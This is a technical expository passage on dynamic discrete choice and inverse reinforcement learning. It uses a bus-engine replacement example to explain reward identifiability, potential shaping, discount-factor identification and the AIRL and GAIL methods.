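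The last explanation is that information is costly. In 2015 Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay studied a person who does not know what the options are worth and can pay to find out, at a price proportional to the reduction in the entropy of their beliefs. This is a model of rational inattention, and it produces logit choices with a bias. Steiner, Stewart and Matějka (2016), in *Rational Inattention Dynamics*, extended the result to repeated decisions. They show that the person behaves like someone who first sets a default probability $q(a)$ for each action without seeing the state, then sees the state and pays to depart from the default. With $\lambda$ as the price of information, the choice probabilities in a single decision are

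$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{q(a)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b q(b)\,e^{Q(s,b)/\lambda}}.$$

In the repeated problem, the default probabilities also depend on past actions and on any free information. Identical bays must share one default probability. Knowing which one to use has no value, so the manager acquires no information about it, and adding an identical bay does not change the total probability of replacement.

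Suppose half of all engines have a fault that only an inspection can reveal. Replacing a faulty engine is worth 2 more than keeping it, replacing a sound one is worth 2 less, and $\lambda=1$. The best default probability of replacement is then 50%, and the manager replaces 88% of faulty engines and 12% of sound ones. An ordinary logit with the same payoffs gives the same figures. If a second bay opens, the logit predicts that 94% of faulty engines and 21% of sound ones will be replaced, while the inattentive manager still replaces 88% and 12%.

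The two models also disagree about changes other than duplicating an option. If only 30% of engines are faulty, the logit still predicts that the manager replaces 88% of the faulty ones. The inattentive manager replaces only 70% of the faulty ones, because looking for faults is useful less often and he shifts his default towards keeping engines. Steiner and colleagues stress that an economist who used standard methods on such a person would predict their behaviour correctly as long as the problem stayed the same, but would usually go wrong if its payoffs or probabilities changed. When conditions change slowly, the default can also look like a switching cost, since the person partly relies on what they did last time.

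Rawat and Rust treat Matějka and McKay's result as applying to a one-off decision and argue that a sequential version would have to track the person's changing beliefs. Steiner and colleagues had already avoided this by reformulating the problem so that the states are observable and choices therefore do not affect beliefs.

### Larger menus and earlier decisions

In the standard model, people gain from having more options, and this affects their decisions long before they use those options. Fudenberg and Strzalecki describe a student who can go to work now and have one job available next period, or go to college and then choose between two. If all jobs are equally good and college is as pleasant as work, the second job adds nothing. With Gumbel shocks and $\beta=0.9$, the student still picks college 65% of the time.

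To correct this, they subtract a penalty that depends on the number of options $n(s)$:

$$V(s)=\sigma\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}-\kappa\,\sigma\log n(s).$$

The parameter $\kappa$ measures choice aversion. At $\kappa=0$ this is the standard model, in which the agent values every additional option, however bad. At $\kappa=1$ the agent wants an extra option only if they would choose it more often than a uniform random pick would. The student then has no reason to prefer college. In the entropy version of the model, $\kappa=1$ means that the agent incurs a penalty for departing from uniform choice, which is one way to describe the effort of avoiding errors.

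The penalty does not solve the bus problem, because it leaves the choice probabilities in a one-off decision unchanged. Painting some of the buses blue still cuts the predicted number of drivers by a third. The penalty also depends only on the number of options, so it is the same whether a new option is a duplicate or not. In the garage, with later values held fixed, the second bay raises the log-sum by 0.32, while the penalty for going from two options to three is $0.41\kappa$. At $\kappa=1$ the manager would rather not have the second bay, and he is indifferent only at $\kappa=0.80$. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) applies the same idea to traffic, where the standard model makes a junction more attractive merely because more roads lead out of it.

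In the standard model, people also tend to decide early. Frick and colleagues give the example of a student with offers from two PhD programmes, who can commit before or after the visit days. She will attend the visits anyway, and the programme starts on the same date either way. Waiting has no downside and she might learn something, so she should wait. Yet they prove that with independent shocks to every action, she commits early more than half the time. If the programmes differ in average value, larger shocks make her even more likely to commit early, although they also give her more to learn.

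This happens because a person receives the shocks when she chooses. The larger of two mean-zero shocks is positive on average, so an impatient person prefers to receive it sooner. With Gumbel shocks, two equally good programmes, $\beta=0.9$ and $\sigma=1$, the expected gain is $0.9\log 2=0.62$ from deciding early and $0.81\log 2=0.56$ from deciding late. She therefore decides early 51.6% of the time, which is a small effect but has the wrong sign.

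Fudenberg and Strzalecki had proved that an agent with Gumbel shocks prefers to decide early, and showed that with enough choice aversion ($\kappa\ge1$) the agent prefers to decide late. Frick and colleagues extended the preference for early decisions to any independent shocks with a positive density everywhere. The preference also holds when people differ in lasting ways, and when shocks are imperfectly correlated across actions within a period.

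Their alternative attaches shocks to immediate consequences instead of actions. Two actions with the same immediate consequence then have the same shock and can differ only in the future they lead to. The student therefore never commits early unless she is exactly indifferent, and two identical bays count as one option.

The choice of model also affects estimates. Suppose people can consume something now, or wait and choose between it and an alternative later. The standard model adds an independent shock to waiting, which makes the first decision noisier, so it takes a larger difference in value to explain the same choice shares. If people actually have shocks only to consumption, and these have a symmetric distribution with a single peak, the standard model's estimate of the discount factor is too low when most people consume at once and too high when most wait.

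However, shocks to consumption alone can give some choices a probability of zero, which is the problem shocks were meant to solve. A shopper who buys tins of tuna to eat later would have no shock when buying them. Fudenberg and Strzalecki defend shocks to actions for this reason, and Frick and colleagues suggest a mixture of both kinds. The problem is less serious in Zurcher's case than in the student's, because keeping an engine and replacing it have different consequences in the same month. It would become serious if the company asked him in January to schedule replacements for June.

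### Data that could separate the explanations

The simplest experiment is to open the second bay. If the replacement rate stays at 38.4%, that supports a shared shock or costly information. If it rises to about 51%, independent shocks, a taste for entropy and some kinds of mistake all remain possible. Both bays should use the same crew and the same engines, since otherwise the second bay might offer a real advantage.

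To separate hidden utility from mistakes, an analyst could record more of what the manager sees. If workshop diaries and drivers' reports make his decisions much easier to predict, at least part of the shock was information he had and the analyst lacked. If they don't, and he would reverse many decisions when he reviews them later, mistakes become a more likely explanation. If information is costly, his treatment of faulty engines should change when inspections become cheaper or faults become rarer, even if the payoffs from replacing those engines stay the same. None of this evidence could refute the forecaster's reading, because the forecaster makes no claim about why the manager acts as he does.

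Choices between menus can measure how much people value having options. Fudenberg and Strzalecki consider a magazine that readers can buy issue by issue or by subscription. Leaving prices aside, someone who would skip a fifth of the issues gives up some flexibility by subscribing. In their model, such a reader subscribes more than half the time only if $\kappa$ exceeds 0.32. Another test would be to offer people the chance to commit early when doing so brings no gain or loss. In 2015 they knew of no evidence on how many people prefer larger or smaller menus, or earlier or later decisions.

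### Whether V measures welfare

Economists often compare policies by the change in $V$, which is reasonable if the shocks are real benefits and the analyst has listed the options correctly. The level of $V$ depends heavily on that list. If we split both actions in Rust's model of the newer buses into identical morning and afternoon versions, Zurcher keeps and replaces engines as often as before, but $V$ rises by $\log 2/(1-\beta)$. With $\beta=0.9999$, the increase is 6,931 units, or $5.6 million per bus.

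A constant like this cancels when an analyst compares two policies with the same options in every state. It doesn't cancel if one policy adds options or moves people into states that have more of them. A reform that sent more students to college would then get credit for every near-identical job listed for graduates.

If the randomness comes from mistakes, welfare is the visible reward the manager earns, and the average shock should not count. If it comes from costly information, welfare is that reward minus the cost of the information, so duplicate options add nothing to it. On the forecaster's reading, $V$ is part of a formula for probabilities and does not measure anyone's welfare.

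Analysts can show this dependence by reporting the two parts of $V$ separately. Permanently opening the second bay raises the garage's visible costs by 0.25 and the value of the shocks by about 2.5. A company that pays for the engines and doubts that the shocks are real should leave the second bay closed.

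## Which rewards the observed choices can reveal

Suppose an economist knows that the manager's choices vary because of Gumbel shocks, and knows the scale of those shocks and the discount factor. Suppose also that the records are long enough to determine every choice probability and transition probability exactly. Many different rewards would still explain the manager's behaviour perfectly, and some of them would give badly wrong predictions once conditions change.

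### What choice probabilities leave open

Taking the log of the softmax rule for two actions gives

$$\sigma\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)} = Q(s,a)-Q(s,b).$$

The records therefore show how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not the level of $Q$ in that state, because adding the same constant to every action's value leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

In a one-off choice this hardly matters, because an observer can predict who will drive to work without knowing whether they enjoy commuting. In a dynamic problem, however, the level of $Q$ in one state is part of the value of every action that leads there. If a worn engine is worth 5 more than the observer thought, any action that leads to one is also worth more, and the reward for that action must be lower to explain the same choices.

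With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, there are $|S||A|$ rewards but only $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent choice probabilities, since the probabilities in each state sum to one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, conclude that the choice probabilities always leave $|S|$ degrees of freedom in the rewards. The two-state garage has four rewards and two replacement probabilities. Without restrictions on costs, Rust's model would have 180 rewards and 90 replacement probabilities.

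One of the free numbers is a constant added to every reward. It does not affect predictions, so Rust could set the operating cost of a new engine to zero. He fixed the scale separately, using the garage's bills. These two normalisations only choose a zero point and a unit. The remaining $|S|-1$ free numbers, one in the garage and 89 for the buses, affect predictions. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, similarly distinguish "representational" ambiguity, which they consider superficial, from "experimental" ambiguity, which an observer can remove by watching the agent in other environments.

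### The family of equivalent rewards

The softmax rule implies that $Q(s,a)=V(s)+\sigma\log\pi(a|s)$. Subtracting the expected future value leaves the reward:

$$r(s,a)=\sigma\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

Cao and colleagues prove that any function of the state can serve as $V$ here, so an observer can choose the values first and then calculate rewards to match. Substituting this reward into the soft Bellman equation cancels the future values and reduces the right-hand side to $\sigma\log\sum_a\pi(a|s)e^{V(s)/\sigma}$, which equals $V(s)$. The equation has only one solution, so the chosen $V$ is the value function for this reward, and the softmax rule returns the observed $\pi$.

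Now take two rewards that explain the same behaviour and subtract one formula from the other. If $h$ is the difference between their value functions, then

$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,h(s')-h(s).$$

This is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. Over a whole history, the added terms are $\beta h(s_1)-h(s_0)$, then $\beta^2h(s_2)-\beta h(s_1)$, and so on. Each month's gain cancels the next month's loss, leaving only $-h(s_0)$. The agent cannot influence the state it starts in, so shaping gives it no reason to act differently.

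Econometricians had found the same ambiguity by another route. Rust proved a version of the result in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved another in 2002. As Kang recounts, shaping is also the only ambiguity in this model. With the same $p$ and $\beta$, two rewards produce the same choice probabilities if and only if they differ only by shaping with some $h$.

Setting $V$ to zero everywhere gives the simplest member of the family, $r(s,a)=\sigma\log\pi(a|s)$. In the garage, these rewards are the negatives of the average shocks in the earlier table, such as $-2.127$ for replacing a new engine and $-0.958$ for replacing a worn one. They fit the records perfectly by construction, but they describe a manager with no reason to think ahead, since every state is worth the same to him.

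### Recovering the rest from an anchor action

Researchers usually supply the $|S|$ missing numbers by assuming that the reward of one action $a_s$, called the anchor action, is already known in every state. The other rewards then follow in three steps.

1. **Find the values.** For the anchor action, the formula for $r$ rearranges to
$$V(s)=r(s,a_s)-\sigma\log\pi(a_s|s)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a_s)\,V(s').$$
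Everything on the right except $V$ is known. The equation is linear, and it has exactly one solution because its right-hand side is a contraction.
2. **Find the choice values** from $Q(s,a)=V(s)+\sigma\log\pi(a|s)$.
3. **Subtract the future:** $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)V(s')$.

In the garage, suppose the economist knows that a replacement costs 2 in either state. Replacing an engine leads to the same prospects whether the old one was new or worn, so step 1 gives

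$$V(\text{new})=-2+2.127+0.45\,[V(\text{new})+V(\text{worn})],$$

$$V(\text{worn})=-2+0.958+0.45\,[V(\text{new})+V(\text{worn})].$$

The solution is $-3.99$ and $-5.16$, the values found earlier by solving the manager's problem. Steps 2 and 3 give $-5.16-0.484+0.9\times5.16=-1.00$ for keeping a worn engine, which is its true running cost, and zero for keeping a new one.

Rust estimated the replacement cost, although Kang, who uses the bus model as an illustration, describes it as given in advance. Rust assumed that a replacement costs the same at every mileage, and this supplies all 89 of the missing numbers that matter. The cost then follows from the choices made about new engines. Keeping or replacing an engine with no miles on it leads to the same future, so the log odds of keeping it equal $RC/\sigma$.

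This is algebraically correct but impractical for estimation. If $RC$ is 11.73, Rust's estimate for the newer buses, a manager would replace a brand-new engine about once in 124,000 months, and Rust had only 8,156 monthly observations. His estimate of $RC$ must therefore depend on the assumption that operating costs rise linearly from zero.

### Five rewards and one faster-wearing engine

Suppose the buses move to hillier routes, and the probability that a new engine is worn by the next month rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A replacement engine now stays new for less time on average. Solving the soft Bellman equation again with the true costs gives $V(\text{new})=-5.78$ and $V(\text{worn})=-6.65$, and the replacement rate for worn engines falls from 38.4% to 28.5%.

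With $\log\pi$ as the reward, the predicted rate stays at 38.4%. A value function of zero still solves the soft Bellman equation whatever the transition probabilities are, so changing them doesn't change the predicted choices.

Other ways of filling the gap give different answers, although every reward in this table exactly reproduces the old replacement rates of 11.9% for new engines and 38.4% for worn ones.

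| How the analyst fills the gap | Keep new | Replace new | Keep worn | Replace worn | Predicted replacement of worn engines on the hills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True costs | 0 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 28.5% |
| Replacing earns 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 28.5% |
| Rewards in each state sum to 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.35 | −0.35 | 33.8% |
| $\log\pi$ | −0.13 | −2.13 | −0.48 | −0.96 | 38.4% |
| Keeping earns 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.18 | 44.3% |

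Setting the reward of replacing to zero makes it wrong by 2 in both states. Because the error is the same in both, it shifts only the zero point, and the prediction is still right.

Setting the reward for keeping an engine to zero, on the grounds that keeping it means doing nothing, can give wrong predictions. The true reward is 1 lower for a worn engine than for a new one. An analyst who assumes that difference away can explain the manager's frequent replacement of worn engines only by concluding that replacing them is nearly free. Under these rewards a worn engine is worth more than a new one (4.84 against 4.19), so faster wear appears to benefit the manager. The analyst then predicts that faster wear will raise the replacement rate, when it will actually lower it.

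Some reward with the chosen anchor always explains the records, so the anchor assumption doesn't limit how well the model can fit them. In that sense, Kang is right to call it "a *normalization*, not a restriction". But the assumption can be false, and it does restrict predictions in a new environment.

The error comes from averaging the shaping term over next states. Ng, Harada and Russell's original term, $\beta h(s')-h(s)$, depends on the state that follows. If the analyst keeps it in that form, its average adjusts when engines start to wear faster, the terms still cancel, and the prediction is correct. The rewards in the table instead contain an average taken at the old wear rate. Since choices reveal only the average, the analyst cannot tell from one environment which part of a reward would change with $p$. Some adversarial methods in machine learning try to learn that part separately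 from the rest.

### Predictions that do not need the true reward

In 2021, Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues studied which counterfactuals depend on such assumptions. Rawat and Rust quote their conclusion, a "call for caution while leaving room for optimism", because important classes of predictions are robust. The shaping formula helps identify these predictions. As long as $p$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the terms in $h$ cancel for any policy, so they cannot affect comparisons between policies.

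For this reason, adding a known amount to some rewards is safe. If the city taxes each replacement by 0.5 units, the predicted replacement rate for worn engines is 29.0% in all five rows of the table. Removing an option is also safe. If the company bans the replacement of new engines, the predicted rate for worn ones is 36.5% in all five rows. Van der Laan and colleagues prove the general result for restricted menus and show that it still holds if the agent also becomes more or less consistent.

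The effect of a percentage change, however, depends on the level of the reward. Raising the replacement cost by a quarter adds 0.5 to the true cost of replacing a worn engine. An analyst who believes the cost is 0.18 would add only 0.05, and would predict a replacement rate of 36.8% instead of 29.0%. An analyst also has to convert a tax in dollars into units of $\sigma$, and for Zurcher this conversion depends on the estimate of $RC$.

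Comparisons of policies in the same environment are also robust, so we can make them using $\log\pi$ as the reward. Starting with a worn engine, the manager had visible costs of 11.10, compared with 10 for never replacing an engine. Under the $\log\pi$ reward, the same two policies cost 5.94 and 4.84. These levels are wrong, but the difference is still 1.10. Van der Laan and colleagues use $\log\pi$ as a "pseudo-reward" to compare policies without claiming to know what the agent wants. They warn that the comparison fails under a different transition law or discount factor.

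When they do need the reward itself, they replace the anchor action with a weaker requirement. The analyst picks any reference policy $\nu$ and assumes that its average reward is known in each state:

$$\sum_a\nu(a|s)\,r(s,a)=g(s).$$

Using an anchor action is the case where $\nu$ always picks that action. The table row whose rewards sum to zero is the case where $\nu$ picks both actions equally often and $g$ is zero. The advantage of this formulation is that $g$ can be estimated from data. If a garage had once decided by coin toss which engines to replace and had recorded its costs, the average cost in each state would determine $g$. In this example the averages would be 1 for new engines and 1.5 for worn ones, and the method would return the true rewards. Assuming that $g$ was zero led to the wrong prediction of 33.8%.

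### Watching the manager in two places

An economist may also be able to find the missing number without assuming it, by observing what the manager does on the hills. All the rows in the table predict the same choices on the old routes, but their predictions for the hills vary, so this observation rules out most of the rows. If the manager replaces 28.5% of worn engines on the hills, only the top two rows remain, and their rewards differ by a constant.

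Cao and colleagues prove this in general. Suppose two agents have the same reward but face transition probabilities $p$ and $\tilde p$, with discount factors $\beta$ and $\tilde\beta$. The reward follows up to a constant if the equations

$$w(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\beta\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s'|s,a)\tilde w(s')\quad\text{for all } s,a$$

force $w$ or $\tilde w$ to be constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping: identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the reward into the same new reward. The flat and hilly routes pass the test. So would two managers on the same routes with different, known discount factors.

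In practice, the environments must differ by a useful amount as well as pass the test. If the hills raised the wear probability only from 0.5 to 0.51, the true costs would imply a replacement rate of 38.0%, and the worst row of the table would imply 38.6%. The economist would need very long records to tell these apart. Cao and colleagues make the same point about the stability of the equations.

Observing choices in more settings helps identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis to three experts. According to Rawat and Rust, they also find conditions under which predictions carry over to a new environment even though the reward is not fully identified. When the observer can design the environments, Amin and Singh's algorithm learns a reward on $d$ states to within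 $\epsilon$ from a number of environments that grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$.

All of this assumes that the reward stays the same across routes. One manager who moves between routes is better evidence than two managers, who may want different things. Even with one manager, hills may change more than the wear rate. If worn engines also burn more fuel on hilly routes, the extra cost will affect his choices, and an economist who assumes the reward is unchanged will misinterpret them.

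A deadline can take the place of a second environment. Suppose the company will scrap its buses on a known date, when engines of either kind become worthless. In the last month the manager has no future to consider, so he replaces 26.9% of worn engines, and the log odds of keeping one equal the difference between the two costs, which is 1. A month earlier he replaces 34.7%, and the log odds are 0.63. The future accounts for the drop of 0.37, and dividing it by 0.45 shows that a new engine is worth 0.81 more than a worn one at the start of the last month. Without a deadline, his choices would not reveal this number. Cao and colleagues give the general conditions, which require that the reward not change over time and that the actions make enough difference to how long the agent spends in each state.

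### Why patience is hard to see

So far the economist knew $\beta$. Choices alone do not reveal it, because the formula for the reward works for any discount factor. In the garage, with a replacement cost of 2, the records imply that a new engine is worth 1.17 more than a worn one, whatever $\beta$ is. The running cost that explains the choices is then

$$c=1.53-0.58\,\beta.$$

A myopic manager with a running cost of 1.53 behaves exactly like a forward-looking one with $\beta=0.9$ and a running cost of 1. But their choices differ on the hills, where the myopic manager would still replace 38.4% of worn engines. Under the tax, the myopic manager would replace 27.4% and the forward-looking one 29.0%. A wrong discount factor can therefore make predictions wrong even when a wrong anchor would not.

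Rust's results show the problem in real data. The evidence against a myopic Zurcher was weaker with a cubic cost curve, and it disappeared when Rust gave each of the 90 mileage bins its own operating cost. With either $\beta=0$ or $\beta=0.9999$, the log-likelihood was then $-110.832$ for the newer buses and $-138.556$ for the 1975 buses. Rust was not much troubled by this, since people often know something about $\beta$ from outside the data.

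Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that most researchers fix $\beta$ at a plausible value such as 0.95. Their alternative is an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some change affects the agent's future but not today's reward. For example, one study looks at drug insurance under the American Medicare programme, where patients paid 25% of their drug costs until the year's total reached $2,510, then all of their costs until it reached $5,726. A patient who looks ahead would cut back before reaching $2,510, even though today's prescription still costs the same, while a myopic patient would cut back only afterwards.

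This method works for the garage's two kinds of route if the running and replacement costs are the same on both. On the hills, the running cost that explains the manager's choices is $1.08-0.09\,\beta$. Setting this equal to the cost for the other routes, $1.53-0.58\,\beta$, gives $\beta$ of about 0.9 and a running cost of about 1.

In general the equation for $\beta$ is not a straight line. Let $K$ be an anchor action with zero reward, and suppose that action $k$ earns the same in states $s_1$ and $s_2$. Write $P_a(s)$ for the row of transition probabilities after action $a$ in state $s$, $P_K$ for the full matrix under the anchor, and $m$ for the list of values $-\log\pi(K|s)$. With $\sigma=1$, Abbring and Daljord's condition is

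$$\log\frac{\pi(k|s_1)}{\pi(K|s_1)}-\log\frac{\pi(k|s_2)}{\pi(K|s_2)}=\beta\,\big[P_k(s_1)-P_K(s_1)-P_k(s_2)+P_K(s_2)\big](I-\beta P_K)^{-1}m.$$

Only $\beta$ is unknown, but more than one value may solve the equation. In Abbring and Daljord's three-state example, both 0.34 and 0.95 do. An agent may respond weakly to the future because they care little about a large difference or a lot about a small one. Abbring and Daljord point out that applied researchers had often assumed that a single restriction of this kind is enough to determine $\beta$. It is enough when the anchor action removes the effect of the past, as an engine replacement does, because the right-hand side is then proportional to $\beta$.

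An exclusion restriction also makes the model testable. Without one, any choice probabilities can be explained by some reward. If costs are equal on both kinds of route, the model allows the manager to replace only between about 27.4% and 38.4% of worn engines on the hills, because a rate outside this range would require a discount factor below 0 or above 1. The result still depends on what the economist assumes about the distribution of the shocks. Abbring and Daljord cite work by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang showing that if the economist knows almost nothing about this distribution, the data no longer narrow down $\beta$ at all.

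### The conditions for reading a reward as a utility

A recovered reward equals the agent's utility, up to a choice of unit and zero point, under the following conditions.

1. The agent maximises the expected discounted sum of that utility plus shocks. The shocks have the distribution the analyst assumes and satisfy conditional independence, and the analyst's lists of states and actions match the agent's problem. (A genuine taste for entropy would do in place of Gumbel shocks.)
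2. The agent's beliefs about what follows each action agree with the transition probabilities the analyst uses.
3. The analyst has the right discount factor, from outside knowledge or from a valid exclusion restriction that leaves only one value.
4. The records determine the choice probabilities in every state that matters, including those of rare actions.
5. The analyst closes the remaining gap with something true. This can be an anchor whose assumed reward is wrong by at most a common constant, a correct average reward for each state, a correct formula for the reward with few enough parameters that no shaped version also fits it, or the same agent's choices in a sufficiently different environment.

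If the other four conditions hold, the reward matches the utility, up to unit and zero point, if and only if the fifth also holds, meaning that the $h$ that separates them is constant. A reward with any other $h$ fits the original records just as well, so the analyst has to look for the error in a new environment or in the garage's accounts.

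## A simulated ant with disabled legs: moving a reward to a new body

Researchers can test a reward that fits the original records by using it to train a robot with a different body. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. They inferred a reward from an ant that ran well on four legs, then disabled and shrank its two front legs and trained a new policy on that reward. Copying the old gait would not work on the damaged ant, but if the reward was for moving forwards, training could find another way to move.

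The researchers trained the expert policy on a known reward with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and hid that reward from the methods under test. In a second, simpler task, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, and the gap in the wall moved from the left side to the right between training and testing.

They compared their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), with two others. GAN-GCL, which Chelsea Finn and colleagues proposed in 2016, infers a reward by comparing whole trajectories instead of single steps. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) copies the expert without trying to recover a reward, so they moved its trained policy to the new task. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

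| What moved to the new task | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

Only the AIRL reward that depended on the state alone produced an ant that moved forwards. The disabled ant turned to face the direction of travel and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the healthy ant ran sideways. It scored less than half as much as an ant trained on the true reward, and without the spread of the five runs it is hard to know how reliable the result was.

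GAN-GCL's failure is weak evidence about transfer, because GAN-GCL also did badly on a healthy ant. In a separate test with no change of body, it scored 460.6, compared with 1,238.6 for AIRL and 1,358.7 for GAIL. GAIL's failure on the new body is more informative, because GAIL imitated well when the body stayed the same.

### A classifier as a reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, questioned why anyone who only wants to imitate an expert should infer a reward first. Their method, GAIL, trains two neural networks against each other, an idea they took from generative adversarial networks, which had become popular for producing realistic images. One network is the learner's policy. The other is a classifier $D(s,a)$, which estimates the probability that a state and action came from the expert and not from the learner. (In the original paper, $D$ is the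 probability that they came from the learner.)

Let $\rho_E(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that the expert spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\rho(s,a)$ the learner's share. With equal amounts of data from both, the best classifier is

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho(s,a)},$$

and the learner's reward is $-\log(1-D)$. If the expert takes some action in some state three times as often as the learner, $D$ is 0.75 and the learner earns 1.39 for it. This encourages the learner to do it more. Once the learner has caught up, $D$ is 0.5 and the same action earns only 0.69.

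GAIL extends Abbeel and Ng's idea from matching a few feature totals to matching the whole distribution of states and actions. On nine simulated control tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the humanoid task, it matched the expert with every dataset size tested, while behavioural cloning, which fits the expert's choices by ordinary supervised learning, never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance.

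However, the classifier is no use for training a new ant. If training succeeds, every state and action earns a reward of 0.69, so crawling forwards is no better than lying still. Earlier in training the reward varies, but it depends on how the current learner's behaviour differs from the expert's and on where a healthy ant's movements lead.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

AIRL uses a classifier of a particular form:

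$$D=\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi(a|s)},$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's current policy and $f$ is a score to be learned. Training alternates between three steps.

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Adjust $f$ so that $D$ separates the expert's steps from the learner's.
3. Improve the policy, using $\log D-\log(1-D)$ as its reward.

The reward in step 3 equals $f-\log\pi(a|s)$. Since $-\log\pi$ averages to the entropy of the policy, the learner solves a maximum-entropy problem with reward $f$ and $\sigma=1$.

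When the learner matches the expert, $D$ is one half everywhere, so $f=\log\pi_E(a|s)$, the log of the expert's choice probability. Kang notes that Hotz and Miller's method takes the same information from the data. As in the garage, using it directly as a reward would predict the same behaviour whatever the environment. An ant with this reward would get the most reward by making a healthy ant's movements.

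Fu and colleagues therefore split the score into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\beta h(s')-h(s).$$

The first part, $g$, is meant to be the reward, and the rest has the form of potential shaping. To see why this might work, suppose the true reward is $r(s)$ and every action has a certain outcome $s'$. The soft Bellman equation then implies

$$\log\pi_E(a|s)=r(s)+\beta V(s')-V(s),$$

so the score fits if $g=r$ and $h=V$. The value function goes into $h$, and $g$ can move to the new ant without it.

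The network design probably helped too. In the continuous control tasks, $g$ was linear and $h$ was a neural network. A linear reward works well for making a robot run forwards if the state includes its speed. Fu and colleagues also trained the classifier on samples from the previous 20 rounds, because a reward tuned only to the latest policy can stop penalising the mistakes of earlier ones. A new ant learning from scratch will make many of those mistakes again.

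### When the split has only one answer

The argument so far shows that the right $g$ and $h$ fit, but others might fit too. Let $\Delta=h-V$ be the error in $h$. Subtracting the true equation from the fitted one gives

$$\beta\Delta(s')=\Delta(s)+r(s)-g(s).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the action, so $\Delta$ must be the same in every state that the agent can reach from $s$ in one step. If $x$ and $y$ can both follow one state, and $y$ and $z$ can both follow another, then $\Delta$ is the same at all three. When such links connect all the states, $\Delta$ is a constant $c$ and $g(s)=r(s)+(1-\beta)c$, so the method recovers the reward up to a constant.

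This result, the disentanglement theorem, requires that the true reward depend only on the state, that the same action in the same state always lead to the same next state, and that the links connect all the states. Kang adds that every state must be reachable in one step from some state, possibly itself, and that training must reach its exact optimum, which nobody can guarantee with neural networks.

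Restricting the reward to states can lower performance when the body stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, another simulated robot, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a reward that could depend on the action and 891.9 with one that could not. A state-only reward cannot, for example, penalise effort directly.

### Why the theorem does not cover the bus garage

Under any state-only reward, the manager in the two-state garage would be equally likely to keep a new engine or replace it, since both choices lead to the same prospects. But he rarely replaces a new engine, because the replacement cost depends on his action.

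If we let $g$ depend on the action as well, the model fits, but the shaping ambiguity returns because for any $h$, some $g(s,a)$ makes the parts add up to the right score on average. Any of the five garage rewards could serve as $g$, including those that gave wrong predictions for the hilly routes, and training does not distinguish the true one from the others.

Fu and colleagues give an example of the danger. A robot can go from its base to A or to B. Returning from A earns 1 and returning from B loses 1, so it should always go to A. With no discounting, an observer could equally conclude that the robot earns 1 for choosing action $a$, which leads to A, and loses 1 for choosing $b$, which leads to B. If someone then swaps the destinations, a robot trained on the second reward will keep choosing $a$ and lose 1 on every trip.

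Redefining the state so that it determines the reward does not make the theorem apply, because wear is still random. Suppose the garage pays for a replacement a month later, and the state records whether a bill is due. If running costs depend only on the engine's condition at the start of the month, the whole reward is a function of the state. But after a replacement, next month's engine is equally likely to be new or worn, so raising the reward for "bill due, engine new" by 1 and lowering the reward for "bill due, engine worn" by 1 changes none of the manager's choices. On the hills, where 90% of new engines are worn by the next month, the altered reward makes replacement look 0.72 more expensive than it is.

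This example contradicts one version of the theorem in the 2017 paper, which doesn't require deterministic transitions. The proof assumes that if two actions lead to the same average $\Delta$, they lead to states with the same $\Delta$. Kang explains that with random outcomes, the transition probabilities must vary enough to rule out every non-constant $\Delta$ whose average is the same for all actions. Randomly generated environments usually meet this condition. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, with 16 states, four actions and random transitions, the state-only version did recover the true reward. Later variants of AIRL replace $h(s')$ with its estimated average over next states. This removes a mismatch with the soft Bellman equation but doesn't make the split unique.

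An anchor action is a more natural way to identify the reward in engine replacement and in other human choices to which economists have since applied adversarial methods. Kang notes that when outcomes are deterministic, AIRL with an anchor action recovers the same reward as the economists' approach.

### Learning from several bodies

A researcher can watch the same expert in more than one environment instead of restricting the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns Cao and colleagues' condition for two environments into a rank test. The test places the matrices $I-\beta_1P^1_a$ and $I-\beta_2P^2_a$ side by side for each action $a$, then stacks the results for all actions. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank $2|S|-1$. For the flat and hilly bus routes, the rank is 3, as required.

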